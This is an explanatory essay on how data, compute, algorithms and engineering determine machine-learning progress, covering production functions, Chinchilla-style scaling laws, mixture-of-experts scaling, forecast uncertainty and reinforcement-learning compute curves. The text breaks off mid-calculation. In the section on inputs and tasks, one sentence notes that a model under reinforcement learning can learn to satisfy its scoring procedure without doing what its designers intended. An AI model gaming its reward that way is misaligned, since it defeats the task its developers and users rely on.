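# How data, compute, algorithms and engineering combine to determine machine learning progress

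## The inputs, the outputs and the idea of a production function

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples and feedback instead of following hand-written rules. Its best-known products are large language models, which read and write text and computer code. Newer models perform better than older ones, and researchers who forecast the field usually attribute the improvement to the data, computing power, algorithms and engineering work that go into a model. Many of them use a production function, a formula from economics that calculates output from the amount of each input. An economist might use one to predict a factory's output from its machines and workers. In the AI version, the output is a more capable model.

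### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts the strengths of these connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Researchers call these strengths weights or parameters. Text enters the network as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word.

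In pre-training, the first stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually followed. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers evaluate the network by averaging its loss over text held out of training.

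Training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per training token, two for the prediction and four for the correction, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2e24 (1.2 × 10²⁴) FLOP.

After pre-training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

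### The four inputs

Data is what a model learns from, and both its amount and its quality matter. Patel and Han (2026) contrast two public collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. OpenWebText, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, available by 2025, is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

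Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, the largest known AI data center in November 2026 had as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

Algorithms are the methods, including the network's architecture, the rule that updates its parameters and the recipe for a training run. The standard example of a change in algorithms, also used in an Epoch AI essay on software progress, is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token directly to the other tokens in view.

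Engineering makes the rest run correctly and at full speed. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and some of them fail. A team that raises utilization, the share of peak speed that goes into useful model computation, from 30% to 45% gets 1.5 times as much training out of the same machines in the same time. Such gains have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if kernels, the small programs that run operations on a chip, are already at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double their speed, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

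### Elasticity and substitution

The most widely used production function is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, or here computing power), L is labor, and A is productivity. The exponent a is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when K rises by one percent and everything else stays fixed. With a = 0.2, doubling the computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Doubling the labor multiplies output by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Doubling both doubles output.

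Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply this formula to AI research as a whole. They took a from payroll statistics instead of fitting it to AI's past progress. In a competitive economy where managers choose the best mix of inputs, labor receives a fraction 1−a of revenue. That fraction is about 80% in American research and development organizations, so a is about 0.2. If computing power doubles every two years, its growth alone then doubles output every ten years, which is roughly how long AI patents and publications took to double. Their index of benchmark results doubled faster, every 2.5 to 3 years, perhaps partly because AI's share of all computing rose while their calculation held it constant.

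Cobb-Douglas builds in a strong assumption about how easily one input can stand in for another. The CES form (constant elasticity of substitution) makes that a separate number, σ:

Y = A·[a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarce input limits output. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of computing power and one unit of labor, with a = 0.5 and A = 1, and then buys more computing power without hiring anyone.

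| Computing power (labor stays at 1) | Output, σ = 2 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

With σ = 0.5, output can never pass 2, no matter how much computing power is added. All three versions start with the same elasticity of 0.5, meaning that one percent more computing power adds half a percent of output. When computing power has grown tenfold, the elasticity has risen to 0.76 in the σ = 2 column and fallen to 0.09 in the σ = 0.5 column. An elasticity measured today is therefore weak evidence of what the elasticity will be after one input has grown much faster than the other.

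### What A contains

Nobody observes A directly. An economist measures output, capital and labor, calculates how much output the inputs explain, and attributes the rest, called the residual, to A. If output and computing power both quadruple while labor stays constant, then with a = 0.5 the inputs explain a factor of 2, and A must have doubled. Better methods raise A, but so does anything else that the economist left out or measured badly.

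AI forecasters often compute the same kind of residual, with training compute as the only measured input, and have tended to call it "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge (2025) objects to this name in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that a large part of the residual comes from better data and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately. He bases this on experience and gives no detailed evidence, but his objection to the name holds whatever the true share of data is. Epoch AI's essay now calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress" for algorithms and data together.

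### Two production functions

Discussions of AI progress often run together two production functions that answer different questions. The training production function turns compute, data and a method into a trained model. The research production function turns researchers and experiments into better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give each its own equation. For training they write

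Y = F(A·C)

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. Their Y is the time horizon devised by the evaluation organization METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% success. For research they write

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve, and E is experiment compute, which a laboratory uses to try things out. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress. A positive β means each further percentage gain in A takes more experiments than the last. After an adjustment period, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If that ratio were 1, a laboratory that tripled its experiment compute every year would also triple A every year, but its progress would slow toward zero if it held its experiment compute constant.

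Compute appears in both equations. More training compute improves the model being trained, while more experiment compute speeds up the improvement of methods for later models. A slowdown in the supply of chips would therefore slow both kinds of progress, and under these assumptions halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends on leaving researchers out of the research equation, a simplification that Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

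The two functions also differ in how their inputs substitute for each other. In F(A·C), a method three times as good needs exactly one third of the training compute to reach the same result, because A and C enter only as a product. This doesn't settle whether more researchers could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined that question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the CES form of the research function, and reached opposite conclusions with their two versions of it.

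Cunningham and colleagues join the two functions in a loop, since capable models now help with the research that improves the methods. The functions still need to be treated separately, because the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and each elasticity must be measured on its own.

### From inputs to tasks

In the training function, data, compute, methods and engineering affect how well a model performs tasks through the loss it reaches in pre-training or the reward it reaches in reinforcement learning. Training acts directly on loss and reward, while users care about the tasks, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct. A small fall in average loss could come from better guesses at punctuation or from better arithmetic, and the average alone does not show which. With reward, a model can learn to satisfy the scoring procedure without doing what its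 designers wanted.

Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict loss from compute and data. Forecasters often leave out loss and relate compute directly to a capability score, as Whitfill and colleagues do with the time horizon. This is convenient, but when the relationship shifts, the score alone cannot show whether the change was in the link from compute to loss or the link from loss to capability.

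### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

There is no natural way to compare a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test with a gain of ten on a knowledge quiz or a slightly lower loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert all such improvements into training compute. They measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the improvement, then estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the same performance without it, assuming the best use of compute in both cases. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

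Suppose an old method needs 3e24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 1e24 FLOP, a threefold gain in efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 1e24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3e24 FLOP, measured against the old method. If the developer also uses five times as much training compute, effective compute rises to 1.5e25 FLOP, fifteen times the starting 1e24.

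Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early version of the idea. They asked how much compute it would have taken to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models, with "nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown by a factor of 7.5 million in those six years. Actual training compute had grown by a factor of about 300,000, by the best count then available, which leaves a factor of 25 for better methods.

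Expressing the gain from an improvement as a single number is a simplification. Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times more compute, because compute tends to help with everything and many improvements help only in one domain. The gain may also change with the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute rather than a constant. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, makes the small model look very efficient, but the usual count omits the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI's essay also notes that distillation does not let a developer at the frontier reach higher capabilities with the same compute.

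The vocabulary is not settled either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the AI research input that physical compute supplies, which is part of the research production function.

### Why engineering seldom has its own term

Bengio and colleagues list three drivers of frontier AI progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) has the same list. Neither includes engineering, partly because Bengio and colleagues define compute to include software and infrastructure as well as chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) also treat compute as a main determinant of capability, but they note that large training runs require sophisticated engineering and that access to chips does not guarantee a powerful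 model.

Whether better utilization counts as more compute depends on how the analyst measures compute. If the analyst counts the operations a training run performed, better utilization raises the total, because the same chips completed more arithmetic. If the analyst instead multiplies chip time by an assumed utilization, as Epoch AI often had to do for its 2022 dataset, using 10%, the same engineering work can be counted in the residual. A run that really achieved 40% would then appear to have used a quarter of its true compute, and its methods would look four times as efficient as they were.

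Other measures count algorithmic and engineering gains together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "compute multiplier" both for a change to the architecture and for a more efficient way of running the same model on its hardware. A multiplier of 2 means that a score that cost $10 million to reach now costs $5 million, whichever kind of change produced the saving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, similarly say that their estimate of algorithmic progress includes improvements to chip vendors' software libraries, which make standard operations run faster without changing the method.

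A separate term would need its own data, which few developers publish. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its components, it considered hardware utilization as a fourth factor but found estimates for only 22 models, which showed utilization rising slightly over time.

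## From model size and data to training loss

Researchers have measured the link from model size and data to pre-training loss more carefully than any other link between the inputs and a model's performance. They train a series of small models, record each model's final loss, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of larger models. Two papers shaped this work but gave developers different advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

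### The Kaplan and Chinchilla experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the training compute C, as long as the others are not in short supply. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The exponent for parameters was −0.076, so doubling them multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The exponents for tokens and compute were −0.095 and −0.050. The shape of the network mattered far less than its size. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

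A fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small model for longer. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. By this rule, 100 times as much compute should go to training a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as many tokens. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. Developers trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

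Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
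2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted one formula for loss to all the runs together.

The exponents for N were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much compute, the model should be about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as many tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later traced the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to details of compute accounting and training settings.

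Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion at the scale of Gopher, which had used 5.76e23 FLOP. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the better allocation may not explain the whole difference. The cost of training limited them to this one comparison at that size. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the change of allocation at 3.7 in their extrapolation to 2023.

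### The loss formula

The formula from the third method has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the network's limited number of parameters, and it would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the part due to stopping training after a limited number of tokens. Together they are called the reducible loss because a developer can shrink them by spending more.

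E is the irreducible loss. Most text could continue in more than one way, so even an ideal predictor cannot be certain of the next token. If two next tokens are equally likely, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Researchers estimate E from the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. E depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it, so losses on different datasets are not comparable.

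Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formula, although they noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero. The omission matters little over a narrow range of small models but causes large errors in extrapolation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a test on Pythia, a public family of models. A power law without E, fitted to the five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out E can also make the exponents look less than half as large as they are.

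### Dividing a compute budget

A developer with budget C wants the N and D that give the lowest loss, subject to C = 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying by N gives

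αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is proportional to the fall in loss from one percent more parameters, and the right side to the fall from one percent more tokens. Both cost one percent more compute, so at the best split they must buy the same improvement. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If β is larger, the data term shrinks faster, so more of any extra compute should go into parameters. Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows that the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

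### A worked budget

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were wrong. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods and Chinchilla itself point to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading the size and compute of each model from the position of its point and the loss from its color. They left out five outliers with very little data per parameter and fitted the formula again:

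L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

One of the original lead authors confirmed the cause of the mistake. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The paper also made the fit less accurate by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Gopher and Chinchilla had a compute budget of C = 5.76e23, so C/6 = 9.6e22. G is 0.120 and the exponent for N is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.513. The best N is therefore 0.120 × (9.6e22)^0.513, about 72 billion parameters, which leaves compute for 1.33 trillion tokens. That is 18 tokens per parameter, close to the real Chinchilla. The parameter term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.077, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.077, or about 1.974. For Gopher's own size and data, the formula gives 2.000.

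| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76e22 | 22 billion | 0.43 trillion | 0.237 | 2.054 |
| 5.76e23 | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.76e24 | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.76e25 | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Raising compute tenfold from Chinchilla's budget lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only 16.2%. The reducible loss falls by a larger proportion, a third with each tenfold increase, but halving it still takes about 49 times as much compute.

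Kaplan's exponent of −0.050 implies an 11% fall in loss for every tenfold increase in compute. The refitted formula gives 10% for a run that starts at 1e20 FLOP, close to the scale Kaplan and colleagues studied. The predictions diverge at larger budgets, where E makes up most of the loss in the refitted formula.

### Parameters and data are complements

The formula also determines how well parameters can replace data. Suppose that α and β are equal, and define output as Y = (L − E)^(−1/α), a number that rises as the loss falls. Then

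Y = [A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

This is the CES production function with r = −α. Its weights A and B do not sum to 1, but that affects only the units of output. Since r = (σ−1)/σ, the elasticity of substitution σ is 1/(1−r), or 1/(1+α), which is about 0.74 for α = 0.35. The refitted exponents are slightly unequal, so σ varies between 0.73 and 0.74. Measuring output differently would not change σ, because it depends only on which combinations of N and D give the same loss.

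With σ at about 0.74, parameters and data are complements. By this formula, a model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens cannot get below a loss of 1.894, however large it is, because the data term stays at 0.077. A developer who increased both inputs would get below that loss with about 56 times Chinchilla's compute. A moderate imbalance raises the loss much less. If the developer used a tenfold increase in compute only to add parameters, the loss would be 1.930, compared with 1.921 from increasing both inputs.

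The value of 0.74 depends on the assumption that the two terms simply add up, so that an extra token helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a public grid of 404 training runs and found that extra tokens lower the loss more in a larger model. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

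With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar form without E, and their exponents imply an elasticity of substitution between 0.50 and 0.56. Parameters and data are complements in both versions, but the strength of that relationship is less certain than the single figure of 0.74 suggests.

### Why developers train past the optimum

The best split minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterward. Each token that a model reads or writes in use takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of half the size costs half as much to run. Developers can make up for the smaller size with more training data. The refitted formula gives the price of three ways to reach a loss of 1.974:

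| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to the optimum | Compute per token in use, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 billion | 3.3 trillion | 93 | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Halving the model size takes 26% more training compute to reach the same loss, and the developer recovers this once users have run about 2.1 trillion tokens through the smaller model. Halving it again takes a far larger increase. Below about 10.6 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough to reach that loss, because the parameter term alone would exceed the reducible loss.

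In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of using the model to the optimization. They concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios, so the 24 trillion tokens in the last row are probably too few.

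The practice is common for small and medium-sized models. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers often still train the largest model of a family near the optimum. Because of this practice, a forecaster who estimates a small model's loss from its training compute, assuming the best split between model size and data, will predict a loss that is too low.

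### Mixture-of-experts models and numerical precision

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues mainly studied dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses the common estimate that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Loss depends on both counts, so a single N can no longer represent model size in both the compute budget and the loss formula.

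*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds sparsity S to the formula, a measure that rises as each token uses a smaller part of the model:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ·N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters. The fourth term is a penalty for sparsity that remains however large the model is, while the last term shrinks as the model grows. When fitted to smaller models, this law predicted the loss of the largest ones with an error below half a percent. At each of five compute budgets, a sparser model could reach a lower loss, with more total parameters and fewer active ones.

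*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that lower sparsity gave better performance, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. However, the two studies hold different things constant. At a fixed total size, using more of the network for each token adds compute and lowers the loss, whereas at fixed compute, sparsity allows a larger network. The first study also found that models with similar total size had widely different losses, so total parameters alone predict loss poorly.

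*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law, not the exponents that set the rate of improvement. Under those conditions, a mixture-of-experts model's advantage over a dense one stays steady as scale increases.

The standard formula leaves out numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. The rule C = 6ND counts an operation the same way whether it uses 16 bits or 8, although chips can perform the 8-bit version faster. Hoffmann and colleagues did the main calculations for Chinchilla in a 16-bit format and kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, so their constants describe training at that precision and may not hold with fewer bits. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues extended the formula to include precision. Czech and colleagues list this among about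 a dozen extensions that cover choices the original formula leaves out.

### How well the fits determine the law

Even for dense models at ordinary precision, the runs are consistent with a range of constants. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is more than half of the improvement in loss from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale. Their estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. At 1e26 FLOP, their 80% interval for the best allocation runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

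Mistakes in allocation waste fairly little compute, because the loss changes slowly around the optimum. Czech and colleagues studied the second Chinchilla method, which fits parabolas to runs with equal compute. The true curve is not a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola falls in the wrong place when α and β differ or when the sampled model sizes are not centered on the optimum. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, the method gave a token count about 60% too high for a budget of 3.8e25 FLOP. This error wasted 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

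Uncertainty about the loss curve matters more when a forecaster converts loss into compute. At 5.76e24 FLOP in the first table, an error of 0.01 in predicted loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.7, and at 5.76e25 FLOP by a factor of about 2.1. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, and searched for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss, depending on the dataset.

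Part of that range comes from a poor search for the best constants, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search does not always fix this. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. The usual error bars may understate this uncertainty. In a simulation for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the true values only 61% of the time at scales beyond the fitted range.

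The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula was accurate for balanced runs but wrong by up to several percent when N and D were far out of proportion. On their own grid of runs, adding the exponent k cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. That result comes from only three models, and on the public grid the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* introduced another formula, Farseer, which extrapolated better than Chinchilla's in that paper's tests. When Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the full public grid, Chinchilla's did better on three of four measures, but Farseer did better on all four when they used only the runs that took less compute.

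*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) argues that the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is fairly robust to changes in how researchers analyze the original data. The ratio is less robust to a change of formula. In the comparison by Videau and colleagues, the ratios recommended with and without the exponent k diverged by a factor of 100 at frontier budgets, and the formula with k followed the measured optimum more closely.

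### Predicting large runs in advance

A forecast published before a run starts is a harder test of a formula than a fit to old data, because nobody can adjust the formula afterward. The Marin Community, an open group that trains language models, made such a forecast for Delphi, a family of models built with one fixed recipe. Its page for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that the group used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, trained on 600 billion tokens with 1e23 FLOP, to within 0.2%. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 0.2% difference in loss at that scale corresponds to a difference of roughly 10% in training compute.

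Forecasts can be inaccurate even when the recipe is fixed. *Meta Models* (2026) compares methods of predicting the loss of seven large Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. A plain fit of the Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 on average, almost as much as the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget, though the two were measured on different text. The Marin forecast missed by 0.018. A machine learning model trained to correct the Chinchilla fit's errors, using each run's settings, reduced the miss to 0.009. The small runs evidently held enough information for a good forecast, but fitting the standard formula in the standard way did not extract it.

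Marin later repeated the test with a mixture-of-experts model of 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, also at 1e23 FLOP. The group announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before training began, and the finished model's loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

This kind of success depends on tuning the small runs carefully. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, but advises caution in extrapolating from them. The forecasts also assume that the large run uses data similar to that of the small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one full pass through their dataset, so D in their formula counts fresh tokens of constant quality, and the formula has no term for repeated or higher-quality text.

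## From compute to reward in reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for pre-training loss do not apply directly to reward in reinforcement learning. Loss means the same thing throughout a run, but designers choose a reward separately for each task, and it can rise unevenly as the model improves. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a video game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. A program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

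Many rewards also have an upper limit. On problems with checkable answers, researchers track the pass rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct and so cannot exceed 1.

The training data are also different, because the model writes the answers it learns from. The data therefore change as the model changes. If the model never solves a problem, it has no correct answer to learn from.

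### Measuring reward in units of compute

Hilton and colleagues got around the uneven scale by replacing reward with compute. They define the intrinsic performance of a trained model as the least compute that any model in the same family, whatever its size, needs to reach the same average reward. If 15 points cost only slightly more compute than 10, the two scores have almost the same intrinsic performance. Across several video games and a digit-labeling task, this quantity followed a power law:

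I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula has essentially the same form as Kaplan's law for language models, with interactions in place of tokens. The best model size again grows as a power of compute, with exponent 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). This exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 in three games from the Procgen benchmark and about 0.76 in the strategy game Dota 2, compared with about 0.5 for language models. The values are uncertain because Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from single long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each compute budget.

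Intrinsic performance cannot forecast the reward of a larger run, because for the most efficient models it equals training compute by definition. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They ran every pair of trained agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. The best agent's rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a survival game, for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would win on about 80% of levels.

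Ratings from small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, while average reward did not extrapolate well. Even so, the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

### Ceiling and speed

For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate itself with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

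R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling is specific to one combination of model, problems and training method.

In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the pass rate on these every 100 steps, using 16 answers per problem. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They tested individual changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

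Some changes raised the ceiling, including a different loss function (the rule that converts rewards into parameter updates), larger batches and longer answers. The chips that generated the answers and the chips that updated the model calculated slightly different token probabilities, and correcting this mismatch by using 32-bit precision in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model reached a ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

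Other changes, including those to how the recipe averaged the loss over answers and normalized rewards, mainly affected speed. Letting the chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model work without waiting for each other made training much faster but had little effect on the ceiling. Part of this gain came from less idle time, which counts as efficiency here because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, not operations.

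The same change can raise the performance ceiling in one recipe and not in another. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached about the same ceiling. Undoing most of the other changes also slowed training and left the ceiling within the error margin of 0.02. Gains measured one at a time on a weak recipe therefore can't simply be added together.

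### An early leader with a lower ceiling

Two of the fitted curves show how a short test can pick the wrong recipe. With answers limited to about 14,000 tokens, ScaleRL had A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it had A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. Assume for illustration that both start from a pass rate of 0.30. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the short-answer recipe has

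(2,542/10,000)^1.92 = 0.072, so R = 0.30 + 0.310/1.072 = 0.589

and the long-answer recipe has

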